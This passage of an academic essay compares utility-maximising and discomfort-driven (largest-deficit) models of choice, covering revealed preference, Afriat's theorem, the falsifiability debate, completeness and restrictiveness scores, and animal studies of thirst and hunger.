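which puts bread above itself. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, uses a cycle of this kind to show that observation can refute the hypothesis. There are infinitely many utility functions, but nobody has to try them one at a time, because the cycle excludes them all.

It is hard to tell from a single choice whether an agent was indifferent. Prices help, because a shopper who buys a bundle of goods passes up every other bundle she could have afforded. If she buys bundle $x$ when bundle $y$ would have cost no more, she reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$, written $x\,R\,y$. If $y$ would have cost less, the preference is strict, written $x\,P\,y$. She could have bought $y$ and spent the change on more goods, so if more is better, she must have liked $x$ more than $y$.

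The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles among these preferences. No series of purchases may run

$$x^1\,R\,x^2\,R \dots R\,x^K \quad\text{with}\quad x^K\,P\,x^1.$$

Two shopping trips are enough to break it.

| Day | Bread, per kilo | Water, per litre | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 kilo of bread, 4 litres of water | 9 | 6 |
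| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 kilos of bread, 1 litre of water | 9 | 6 |

On Monday the shopper could have had Tuesday's purchase for 6 coins and kept 3, so she strictly preferred Monday's. On Tuesday she could have had Monday's purchase for 6 coins and kept 3, so she strictly preferred Tuesday's. No utility function that rises with the amount of bread and water can fit both preferences.

A maximiser who always wants more will obey the axiom. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (written in 1964, published in 1967). His result, known as Afriat's theorem, is that if a finite set of purchases obeys the axiom, then some continuous, increasing utility function rationalises it. Maximising such a function therefore implies nothing about a shopper's purchases beyond the axiom.

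The theorem also gives a recipe for building the function. For each purchase $x^t$, made at prices $p^t$, we look for a utility level $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$, roughly the value of an extra coin that day, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

The last term is the extra money purchase $s$ would have cost on day $t$, converted to utility. In the table, Tuesday's purchase would have cost 3 coins less than Monday's at Monday's prices, so its utility must be lower by at least $3\lambda$, using Monday's $\lambda$. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's purchase would have been the cheaper one, so its utility must be lower than Tuesday's, and no numbers satisfy both conditions.

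Suppose instead that on Tuesday she buys 1 kilo of bread and 7 litres of water, again for 9 coins. On Monday this would have cost 15, which she did not spend, so there is no cycle. We can set both values of $\lambda$ to 1, Monday's utility to 0 and Tuesday's to 4. With $b$ for kilos of bread and $w$ for litres of water, the function

$$U(b, w) = \min(b + 2w - 9,\; 2b + w - 5)$$

then rationalises both trips. Nothing that costs 9 coins or less on Monday has a utility above 0, nothing that costs 9 or less on Tuesday has one above 4, and her two purchases reach exactly those levels.

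Any utility from 3 to 6 for Tuesday's purchase would have worked as well. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which uses the theorem to test for rationality without an answer key, notes that many utility functions may fit the same finite data. The theorem also guarantees that the function in the example is concave, which roughly means that extra bread and water never become more valuable as she gets more of them. As *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains, the hypothesis that a consumer maximises a concave utility has the same empirical content as the much looser hypothesis that there is always some slightly different bundle she would like better. A record of this kind therefore can't prove a psychologist wrong for thinking that each mouthful brings less relief than the one before.

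Economists also measure how badly a record violates the axiom by shrinking the budgets until the conflict disappears. The score is the fraction of the budget that remains. The shopper in the table scores two thirds, because cutting her budget from 9 coins to 6 makes the purchase she passed up each day cost as much as her whole budget. A high score means little if prices hardly moved, because few possible purchases would have broken the axiom.

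Under the discomfort rule, an agent with no deficit above its threshold stops buying, even if it has coins left. This conflicts with the assumption that more is always better, but a record of only what the agent spent can't show the conflict. If the record also shows what the agent had to spend, a single trip with coins left over violates the assumption, because the agent could have afforded something better and didn't buy it. But a maximiser who has had enough bread, or who is saving for winter, would also leave coins over. Unspent money therefore refutes the assumption that the agent always wants more of the goods in the shop, but it doesn't rule out either model.

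### The discomfort rule in one state and in several

In a fixed bodily state, an agent that follows the discomfort rule chooses consistently. If thirst is its largest need, it ranks each option by how much it expects the option to relieve thirst, and that ranking doesn't depend on which other options are available. Expected relief of thirst therefore serves as a utility function. If all its deficits are below the threshold, the agent stays put, which maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to staying put and 0 to everything else.

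Choices still fit one ranking under Locke's restriction to uneasinesses that the agent can remove at the time, even though which need the agent acts on then depends on the available options. For example, an agent that puts thirst before hunger will act on its hunger when there is nothing to drink. Its ranking starts with everything that relieves thirst, in order of how much thirst it relieves, followed by everything else, in order of how much hunger it relieves. A utility function can represent this ranking by giving each option that relieves thirst a score of 100 plus the amount of thirst it relieves, and every other option a score equal to the amount of hunger it relieves, as long as no meal relieves hunger by 100 or more.

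Both models predict that an agent in a fixed state will obey the axiom, so this behaviour does not support the utility-maximising model over the discomfort-driven one.

When an observer pools choices from different states, the choices can conflict even if each was sensible in its own state. No fixed ranking of bread and water allows an agent to take bread over water when hungry and water over bread when thirsty. The conflict can arise even if no pair of options is repeated. An agent that takes bread over water when hungry, water over a blanket when thirsty, and a blanket over bread when cold produces Mongin's cycle. The shopper in the table may have been very thirsty on Monday and very hungry on Tuesday, and bought what she needed most although it was expensive.

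State-dependent utility can explain all of these cycles. If bread has a utility of 2 and water 1 when the agent is hungry, and the reverse when it is thirsty, then an agent that switches between them is still maximising utility. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, describe a diner who takes beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who doesn't know about the weather sees him choose different dishes from the same menu, but one who does can rank four options, stew in the cold, stew in the heat, salad in the cold and salad in the heat, in a single order that fits every meal.

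### Which changes to allow

Including the weather or the chooser's hunger in the description of the options is reasonable. But the trivial utility function was built the same way, by including the date. We therefore have to decide which changes in circumstance may change an option's value.

In the strictest form of the utility-maximising model, the value of an option doesn't depend on the agent's internal state. Bread then has the same value whether or not the agent has eaten, so a single reversal in the agent's choices refutes the model. Few people would defend this form of the model for food and water.

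A more plausible answer is that the agent has one stable utility function over the levels of thirst and hunger it has after choosing, and that its bodily state beforehand matters only because it affects those levels. This maximiser could copy the discomfort-driven agent's switch from drink to soup. But whatever values we give it, it cannot copy that agent in a test that starts the two agents in different states and offers options that lead to the same two results.

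| Starting thirst and hunger | Option leaving 3 and 5 | Option leaving 4 and 1 | Discomfort rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | drink | soup | drink |
| 5 and 6 | broth | stew | stew |

The drink and the soup are the same as in the earlier example. The broth relieves thirst by 2 and hunger by 1, and the stew relieves thirst by 1 and hunger by 5. An agent that cares only about where it ends up must choose the same result from both starting points, unless it is indifferent between the results. The discomfort-driven agent serves whichever need is larger at the start, so it ends with thirst of 3 and hunger of 5 in one case and thirst of 4 and hunger of 1 in the other.

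A defender of the utility-maximising model could answer that quenching a great thirst is a pleasure, so the starting point should count as part of the outcome. That is a fair point about pleasure, but if utility may depend in any way on the agent's starting state, each state gets its own ranking, and only inconsistent choices within one state can refute the model. The discomfort rule never produces such choices, so nothing it predicts could count against the utility-maximising model. And if no state ever recurs exactly, because the agent is always a little older or more tired, the model fits any choices, just like the function that assigns 1 to whatever happened.

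Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013), in *Prices versus Preferences*, let a consumer's tastes vary over time and work out the smallest variation that would rationalise the purchases. They use this to ask how far changes in tobacco consumption came from prices and how far from tastes. In the general form of their model, utility depends on a taste parameter that may differ at every date, so the model could fit any purchases if they didn't look for the smallest variation. A small shift in taste that follows the number of hours without food is easier to believe than a large one that appears only when the purchases would otherwise violate the axiom, but the size of a shift doesn't show whether a discomfort caused it.

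Differences in state can also affect a choice record without anyone noticing. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) reports experiments with starlings showing that apparent irrationality could come from differences in bodily state that training had produced.

### When an option arouses the discomfort

So far, the agent has had its discomforts before seeing the menu, but an item on the menu can also cause them. Suppose a hungry diner chooses soup over ginger tea. If a plate of spoiled fish is then added as a third option, the smell makes him queasy. Nausea replaces hunger as his most pressing discomfort, so he takes the ginger tea. The fish has reversed his choice between soup and tea, even though he never wanted it.

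The diner's choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, a simpler rule than Afriat's. The axiom says that if an agent picks one option from each menu and takes $x$ when $y$ is on offer, it must never take $y$ when $x$ is on offer. No utility function over soup, tea and fish fits the diner, but one does fit if each dish counts as a different option depending on what else is on the menu, so that "soup" and "soup beside bad fish" are separate options.

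Dasgupta and his co-authors discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes an apple from a tray that holds several apples, oranges and pears. When the tray holds several oranges and only one apple, he takes an orange, because taking the last apple would be rude. His choices violate the weak axiom if the options are described only as fruit, but not if "take one of several apples" and "take the only apple" count as different options. His choices can also be read as discomfort-driven, since the thought of seeming greedy may make him uneasy.

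An extra option can reverse a choice without making anyone uncomfortable. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from game theory in which a player chooses $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$, but chooses $c$ when $b$ is removed. When $b$ is available, the other player can rule out $c$, because $b$ does at least as well against every reply. The other player then makes a reply that gives $a$ a payoff of 2 and $b$ a payoff of 1. Without $b$, the other player's best reply gives $c$ a payoff of 1 and $a$ a payoff of 0. The player wants the highest payoff in both cases, but the result of choosing $a$ changes, so an observer who lists acts instead of outcomes will wrongly judge the choices inconsistent.

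Temptation is the case closest to Locke's drunkard. He may drink tea contentedly at home and find it hard to drink tea in a room with a bottle of wine. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model such people by looking at two choices. The agent chooses a menu, and later chooses an item from it. Their model gives each item $x$ a commitment value $u(x)$, which is how good the item would be if it were the only one available, and a temptation value $v(x)$, which is its pull at the moment of choice. The value of a menu $A$ is

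$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

The agent takes the item on the menu with the highest $u + v$. If that isn't the most tempting item, the agent incurs a self-control cost equal to the difference in temptation between the two.

Let tea have a commitment value of 10 and no pull, and let wine have a commitment value of 4.

| Menu | Value if the wine's pull is 5 | Value if the wine's pull is 8 |
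|---|---|---|
| tea only | 10 | 10 |
| wine only | 4 | 4 |
| tea and wine | 5 (he takes tea) | 4 (he takes wine) |

If the wine's pull is 5, the drunkard resists, but resisting takes 5 off the value of his evening, so tea with wine available is worth half as much to him as tea alone. If the pull is 8, he gives in, and having tea available adds no value. In both cases he would pay to have the wine taken off the menu beforehand. An ordinary maximiser would never do that, because she values a menu as much as the best item on it, and removing an item can't improve the best.

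A record of what the drunkard drinks would not reveal any of this, because once he is at the table he maximises $u + v$, a stable utility function, and his choices there obey the weak axiom. The evidence of temptation is in his choice of where to spend the evening. Gul and Pesendorfer thus restore a utility function, but it is defined over menus and includes a term that looks much like Locke's uneasiness, so their model does not clearly support either side. A maximiser who foresees the discomfort of resisting will avoid the tavern, but an agent moved only by present discomfort has no reason to avoid it in the afternoon, before the craving comes, unless the prospect already troubles him.

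The model does rule out some patterns of choice. Under its set betweenness axiom, if an agent likes one menu at least as much as another, the two combined must rank somewhere between them. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose tea alone is worth 10 to the drunkard, and wine and a pipe each tempt him with a pull of 5. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula only the most tempting item counts, so tea with both temptations present is worth 5, the same as tea with one. If the two cravings add up, resisting both lowers the value of the evening by 10, to nothing. The disagreement resembles the one between Locke, who let the most pressing uneasiness decide, and Leibniz, who added them up. Here, though, a choice between menus could settle it.

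Dekel and colleagues propose weaker axioms that allow such cases. One of them requires that, for every menu, the agent would rather commit in advance to some item on it than keep the whole menu open. Someone who would rather keep a menu open than commit to any item on it would violate even this axiom.

### The dispute over falsifiability

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that no observation could refute the maximising hypothesis in its general form. His version, as Mongin quotes it, is "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Boland reasoned that we can't verify the hypothesis because there is no end to the decision makers we would have to check. We can't refute it either, because there is no end to the things a person might be maximising, and failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. The claim "For every metal there is some acid that dissolves it"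 can't be refuted for the same reason.

Logically, Mongin's cycle is a good answer to this, because it excludes infinitely many functions at once. Dasgupta and his co-authors add a counterexample: the claim that, for every person, there is some pollutant in the air they breathed as an infant that turns everyone exposed to it bald by 25. This claim has the same logical form as Boland's sentence, and a single 30-year-old with a full head of hair refutes it.

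Boland replied that he had been writing about how economists use the hypothesis. When one utility function fails, a defender can always assert that the person maximises another, which Boland called a strategy of immunisation. But no utility function fits a cycle of choices if the options stay as first described. The defender has to change the description by adding the weather, the date or the agent's mood, so the strategy works against a cycle only if opponents accept that change.

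Dasgupta and his co-authors think that opponents of the utility-maximising model must let its defender redescribe the options. An apple on a tray has endless features, and only the agent's point of view settles which of them matter. An observer who finds a violation can't tell whether the agent was inconsistent or the description left out something he cared about. They conclude that observation can neither refute nor verify the hypothesis that an agent maximises utility. A diner who doesn't care about the weather, and who picks between stew and salad on a whim, might happen to take stew on every cold day and salad on every hot one. An observer who included the weather in the description of the options would then mistake him for a maximiser. In their view, only someone who controlled every conceivable feature of the situation, and knew it, could be sure.

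The argument is sound, but it proves less about utility than it seems to. They say themselves that it is an instance of a general difficulty, the Duhem–Quine thesis that scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about the conditions. The discomfort rule faces the same problem, because an observer who sees it fail may have overlooked one of the agent's needs. Their argument rules out a conclusive test of the bare claim that people maximise something, but we can still test whether a particular animal maximises a particular kind of function over options described in advance.

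In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) ask which of a theory's claims are falsifiable, a more exact question than whether the theory is. They define a theory's empirical content as what remains when we weaken the theory just enough that every remaining claim is falsifiable. Two theories with the same content are observationally equivalent. They prove that we can always express this content as a list of prohibitions, each ruling out a particular combination of observations. The ban on cycles is one such prohibition.

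One of their examples bears directly on the discomfort rule. A thirsty agent ranks options by how much they relieve thirst, and uses the relief of hunger only to break ties. If both amounts can vary continuously, no utility function represents this ranking, because each level of thirst relief would need its own stretch of the number line, and there are more levels than separate stretches. This agent seems provably not to be maximising any utility, yet a finite record of its choices will never reveal this, because we can always find numbers that put finitely many options in the right order. The existence of a utility function, as opposed to a consistent ranking, is one of the claims we give up when we weaken the theory.

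Whether choice records can test the theory of consistent ranking also depends on what we can observe. If we can observe that an agent finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, but never that it does not, then no data can refute the theory, because an agent indifferent between everything would fit any data. The choices of Afriat's shopper can test it only because we assume that she wants more. Given that assumption, if she buys one bundle when another would have cost less, we can infer that she strictly prefers the one she bought.

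Chambers and colleagues also apply their method to theories that treat a person as several selves, each with a fixed ranking of the options. Suppose the hungry self ranks bread above water above a blanket, the thirsty self ranks water above the blanket above bread, and the cold self ranks the blanket above bread above water. If the majority decides each choice, the person takes bread over water, water over the blanket and the blanket over bread. This is Mongin's cycle again, but without a change of state. Observing it in a fixed state would count against both Locke's rule and the stable utility function, and in favour of a theory of several selves.

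A theory of committees can rule out as little as the trivial utility function does. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any complete pattern of pairwise choices can result from majority voting in some committee, if the committee can be as large as we like. But if the number of selves is fixed in advance, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya prove that every claim of the theory is falsifiable, provided that the voting rule treats all options alike and settles each pair by how the selves rank that pair. Their selves have rankings but no intensities, so the proof doesn't directly cover Slime Mold Time Mold's governors, whose votes grow with their errors. Still, a theorist who can add a governor for every choice that doesn't fit has as much freedom as one who can add a date to every option.

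Their framework also shows that two claims can rule out more together than they do separately. One claim might be that an animal's ranking of bread and water depends only on its hydration and blood sugar, and the other that both were the same on two mornings. A choice record cannot refute either claim taken separately. But if the animal took bread over water on one morning and water over bread on the other, and was not indifferent, at least one of the claims is false. A blood test could check the claim about the two mornings, if we admit evidence other than choices. A defender of the utility-maximising model could still say that something else had changed, such as the temperature of the room. The animal might then still be maximising something, but the defender would have given up the claim that only hydration and blood sugar matter.

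## Comparing the models by prediction and economy

Since both models can be adjusted to fit any record of choices, a good fit alone is little evidence for either. Some economists, who have the same problem with their own models, now score each model separately on how well it predicts real behaviour and how badly it fits made-up behaviour.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan defined completeness in 2022 as the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that a model delivers. No rule predicts perfectly, because people facing the same choice often choose differently. Completeness therefore compares the model with the best possible rule that uses the same information:

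$$\kappa = \frac{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{model}}}{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{naive}}$ is the average error of some simple rule, $e_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the model's best-fitting version, and $e_{\text{best}}$ is the error that remains under the best possible rule. In *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, Fudenberg and Liang (2020) predicted each person's certainty equivalent for a lottery, the sure sum the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. A naive rule that predicts the lottery's average payout had a squared error of 98.3, a leading economic model had 64.9, and the best possible rule had 61.6. The model therefore reduced the error by 33.4 points out of a possible 36.7, a completeness of 91%.

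A model could score that well because it describes people accurately, or because it would fit almost anything. To tell these apart, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure restrictiveness. They first decide which behaviours count as possible, then draw many of them at random and fit the model to each. If $d(F, f)$ is the error that remains when the model $F$ comes as close as it can to the made-up behaviour $f$, then

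$$r = \frac{\text{average of } d(F, f)}{\text{average of } d(f_{\text{naive}}, f)}.$$

A model with $r = 0$ fits every possible behaviour, and a model with $r = 1$ fits made-up behaviour no better than the naive rule does. A model that is both complete and restrictive predicts what people do and would have fitted poorly if they had behaved differently.

Fudenberg and colleagues scored models in three settings. The lottery data come from 179 people who valued 25 two-prize lotteries. The game data record what people did the first time they played each of 466 games. The village data show what share of households in 43 Indian villages took up small loans after a lender asked local leaders to tell others about the loans.

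| Setting | Model | Adjustable numbers | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Lotteries | Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Games | Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Games | One step of reasoning, with noise | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Games | Cognitive hierarchy, with noise | 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Villages | Leaders' network position | 1 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
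| Villages | Eight network statistics | 8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Villages | Spread of gossip | 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Cumulative prospect theory, which treats both the value of money and the weight of probabilities as nonlinear, predicts the lottery data very well. But with only three adjustable parameters, it can also closely fit nearly any set of valuations in which better lotteries get higher values. A regression on eight network statistics is far more restrictive, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's flexibility. Restrictiveness also depends on the setting, and prospect theory's rises to 0.57 for lotteries with three prizes and 0.83 for lotteries with six.

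In the villages, the detailed model of gossip does worse on both scores than a regression on how well connected the leaders are. In the lottery data, neither model does better on both, and Fudenberg and colleagues offer no formula for weighing one score against the other.

Both scores assume that we can write the model down as a formula. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, drop this assumption. They treat anything that takes in data and returns predictions as a procedure, feed it samples of made-up behaviour, and measure its errors on cases it has not seen. One test used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, to write programs that predict lottery valuations. When it wrote a program in one go, without running any code, completeness was 0.988 and restrictiveness was 0.33. Letting it run code and revise its program left completeness almost unchanged, at 0.989, but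 lowered restrictiveness to 0.03. The second procedure therefore predicted real people about as well as the first, but could also fit almost any made-up behaviour.

A low score of this kind shows that a procedure is flexible, but a high score is harder to interpret because the procedure may just be bad at learning. Still, a researcher could use the method to score a simulation of competing governors, like Slime Mold Time Mold's, without first working out everything the simulation permits.

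### Nine choices between drink and soup

Suppose an experimenter deprives an animal of water and food so that its thirst is 5, 7 or 9 and its hunger is 4, 6 or 8. In each of the nine conditions, the animal chooses once between the drink, which relieves thirst by 3, and the soup, which relieves thirst by 2 and hunger by 4. Nine choices between two options give $2^9 = 512$ possible records.

If the drink and the soup have fixed, unequal utilities, the animal must choose the same one every time, so a fixed utility function permits 2 records. An unrestricted state-dependent utility function can rank the options differently in each condition, so it permits all 512. The largest-deficit rule, which is the discomfort rule with every need above the threshold, permits only 1 record if thirst and hunger have equal weights. The animal takes the drink in the six conditions where thirst exceeds hunger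 and the soup in the other three. If the experimenter may adjust the weight on thirst after seeing the choices, the rule permits 10 records, because as the weight rises, the conditions switch from soup to drink one at a time, starting with the one where hunger is smallest relative to thirst.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success in 1991 that uses such counts. It is the share of observations that a theory gets right minus the share of possible outcomes that it permits. A theory that permits everything is always right and scores $1 - 1 = 0$. If the animal follows the larger need, the equal-weight rule scores $1 - 1/512$, or 0.998, and the adjustable rule scores $1 - 10/512$, or 0.98. Selten's measure counts only exact fits, so it can miss how close a theory comes to data it doesn't permit, as Fudenberg and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. The first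 requires the second of two numbers to be larger than the first, and the other permits every other square of a fine grid. Each permits half of all possible data, but all possible data lie close to a permitted square of the grid, so the grid model's restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first model.

We can compute both scores for the animal using a coin toss as the naive rule, which gets 4.5 of the nine choices wrong on average. The last three columns give each model's completeness if the animal follows its larger need, always takes soup, or takes the drink only in the middle and four corners of the three-by-three grid.

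| Model | Records permitted | Restrictiveness | Larger need | Always soup | Middle and corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deficit, equal weights | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fixed utility | 2 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Largest deficit, adjustable weight | 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Unrestricted state-dependent utility | 512 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If an animal follows its larger need, the evidence favours the equal-weight rule, which fits perfectly and is the most restrictive model. This holds only if the experimenter fixed the weights beforehand, since anyone can pick the right weights afterwards. If the animal always takes soup, the evidence favours the fixed utility function. The adjustable rule also fits, by giving thirst almost no weight, but it would have fitted eight other records that a fixed utility function rules out. Only the unrestricted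 function fits the middle-and-corners pattern. If the animal repeated this pattern the following week, the other models would clearly be missing something real, but the unrestricted function would still predict nothing about a tenth condition.

Description length, which the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, combines fit and economy in one number. The best model records the data in the fewest bits, counting both the bits that specify the model and the bits that list its mistakes. A plain list of nine two-way choices takes 9 bits. If the animal follows its larger need, and we ignore the bits needed to state each rule in words, the equal-weight rule takes about 3.3 bits, just to give the number of exceptions, from none to nine. The adjustable rule takes another 3.3 bits to specify which of its ten records applies. The fixed utility function takes about 10.7 bits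 because its three exceptions must be listed, so it does worse than the plain list, which uses no model. With so few choices, the bits needed to state the rules could change this order, but they matter less as the record grows.

The table omits two other forms of the maximiser. One has a stable utility function over the levels of thirst and hunger left after the choice. If we assume only that less thirst and less hunger are better, this maximiser can produce all 512 records, because taking the soup always means accepting one more unit of thirst in return for four fewer of hunger, and the function can value that exchange differently at every starting point. The test with broth and stew, in which different starting states lead to the same results, would restrict the choices this maximiser can produce.

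The other form adds up needs but weights each by its current strength. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) uses this formula for drinks that contain both water and salt. Here the drink is worth $3\kappa_t$ and the soup $2\kappa_t + 4\kappa_h$, where $\kappa_t$ and $\kappa_h$ are the drives for water and food. The animal takes the drink when $\kappa_t$ is more than four times $\kappa_h$. If each drive is proportional to its deficit, and the ratio of the two constants of proportionality is adjustable, this model permits the same ten records as the adjustable largest-deficit rule. So no score based on these nine choices can distinguish an animal that serves one need at a time from one that adds them up.

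### Fits to real choices

Few researchers have fitted need-based and fixed-reward models to the same choices, and there seems to be no such comparison from 2025 or 2026. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review models that define reward as a fall in drive. They show that, with suitable assumptions about the drive, these models produce familiar behaviour such as avoiding risk and preparing for a coming need. Some studies fit these models to animal data. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, simulated agents tuned to rodents' salt-seeking reproduced how it varied with taste and salt depletion. Such results show that a need-based model can fit the data, but not how many other patterns it could also have fitted or whether a rival model would have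 done better.

Korn and Bach's experiment in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (2015) comes closest to a direct test between the two kinds of model. Its 22 participants chose between imaginary places to forage for up to three days. They lost an energy point each day, gained points if foraging succeeded, and "starved" if they reached zero, in which case they earned nothing for that trial. They also faced the same odds presented as casino gambles. Korn and Bach compared economic models with models that included the probability of starving, penalising each for its adjustable parameters.

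A model that combined the average payout with the probability of starving fitted the pooled choices best. Its log evidence, summed over the group, was 37 units higher than that of the best of the other economic models. Models with a starvation term also fitted better in the casino version, where nobody had mentioned food. However, such models fitted best for only 11 of the 22 participants.

Korn and Bach conclude that biological principles explain these choices better than maximising the utility of the final outcome. But their winning model is itself a utility-maximising model. It values a gamble at its average payout plus $\xi$ times the probability of ending at zero, where $\xi$ is negative for most participants. That sum equals

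$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x), \qquad U(0) = \xi, \quad U(x) = x \text{ for } x > 0.$$

With $\xi = -4$, for instance, ending on zero is as bad as losing four points. The experiment is evidence that people especially dislike ending with nothing, and evidence against the economic models that Korn and Bach tested. It provides little evidence about present discomfort, because the participants' hunger was imaginary and the starvation they avoided was in the future.

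Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested something close to the largest-deficit rule with real needs. They let mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose repeatedly between water and salted liquid food. Under the rule, a mouse should choose the reward that meets its larger need until the two needs are equal, and then alternate regularly. Instead, the mice took one reward in long runs and then suddenly switched. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and its last choice predicted the next one better than its needs did.

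Relative need still mattered, since thirstier mice chose water more often. Richman and colleagues fitted a model with three adjustable numbers in which needs bias a persistent, randomly drifting goal, and its simulated runs and switches closely matched the real ones. The mice's choices therefore contradict the strict largest-deficit rule but are consistent with a looser need-based model. A model with a fixed preference and random errors would not explain why the choices followed need, though Richman and colleagues did not fit one.

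One weakness of their measure of need is that they inferred it from later choices. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it went on to collect before it stopped. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation to obtain water* avoids this problem by using blood samples, which researchers drew from monkeys every 15 minutes while the monkeys worked for water. The concentration of the blood fell as the monkeys drank, which gave a measure of thirst that did not depend on what they chose next.

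A need-based prediction can also fail. The budget rule of foraging theory holds that an animal short of energy should gamble, because the safe option may not keep it alive. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, gave mice a safe lever and a risky lever with the same average payoff. Well-fed mice pressed both equally, but mice deprived of food or water and working for sugar solution preferred the safe one, the opposite of the prediction. A utility function that ignored deprivation would not explain the change either. A drive-reduction model can explain it, since Yoshida and colleagues derive risk aversion from the shape of the drive. Need-based models therefore can't be tested as a single group, because some predict gambling under deprivation and others predict caution.

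In practice, the two families also overlap. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) defines motivation as the gap between the desired and present levels of a resource, and makes utility depend on that gap. *When is it Worth Working?* uses a utility model to describe how rats work for water. The model has two adjustable numbers, the rat's satiety point and its dislike of work. A satiety point is a target, so this utility-maximising model also includes a deficit.

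By contrast, *Worth the work?* split monkeys' sessions into quarters, estimated a separate utility function for each, and found that the value of juice fell as the monkeys drank. Four separate functions could have fitted a rise as easily as a fall, whereas a model with a satiety point has to predict a fall.

### When economy picks the wrong mechanism

The shortest adequate description of an animal's choices may not describe what produces them. Suppose the animal's drive is the straight-line distance from its targets, as in one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, with thirst and hunger counting equally. At a thirst of 9 and a hunger of 4, the drink would leave a drive of about 7.2 and the soup a drive of 7, so the animal takes the soup, as it does in the other eight conditions. Every choice depends on its bodily needs, yet the comparison favours the fixed utility function, which leaves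 them out.

*State Dependent Valuation*, which estimates people's utility functions when they are hungry or thirsty, treats this economy as an advantage, calling a utility function the most compact description of a consistent chooser's attitude to risk. That may be true, but a compact description can mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose. In the simulated markets of *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, for example, a flexible model of demand fitted the products' market shares better than a simple one, but was worse at estimating how a change in one product's price would affect the sales of the others, which is often what economists want to know.

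The scores also depend on which behaviours we count as possible. Many of the 512 records are odd, such as one in which extra thirst makes the animal switch from the drink to the soup. If we exclude every record in which more thirst favours the soup or more hunger favours the drink, only 20 remain.

| Model | Restrictiveness, 512 records | Restrictiveness, 20 records |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deficit, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.53 |
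| Fixed utility | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Largest deficit, adjustable weight | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The fixed utility function is now the most restrictive model, and the adjustable rule excludes hardly anything beyond what common sense already rules out, even though the models and the animal are the same as before. The size of this effect varies in real applications. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 when Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the requirement that better lotteries get higher values. But it was 0.12 in the later work, which drew its made-up behaviours in a different way and from a wider range of lotteries.

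Testing the models on choices in new conditions makes the comparison less dependent on such decisions, because once the models are fitted, their predictions can be checked without deciding how many other records were possible. Suppose the experimenter raises thirst to 12 and keeps hunger at 4. The animal with the combined drive switches to the drink, which leaves a drive of about 9.8, compared with 10 for the soup. The fixed utility function still predicts soup.

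A new option can separate the two models that allowed the same ten records. Suppose the animal followed its larger need in all nine conditions. The largest-deficit rule fits this record with equal weights, and the adding model fits it if each unit of thirst counts about four times as much as a unit of hunger. Suppose we then replace the soup with a thin one that relieves thirst by 2 and hunger by only 1. Under the largest-deficit rule, the animal still takes the soup in the three conditions where hunger is larger. Under the adding model, it takes the drink in all nine, because the thin soup no longer provides enough food to make up for relieving less thirst than the drink.

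Researchers can search for such conditions systematically. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to find games in which a successful model of first play would probably fail, then recruited people online to play them. The players chose the model's predicted action less often in these games. Restrictive models may also have an advantage in new conditions. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Isaiah Andrews and co-authors in which economic models carried over to new lottery data better than flexible machine-learning models did.

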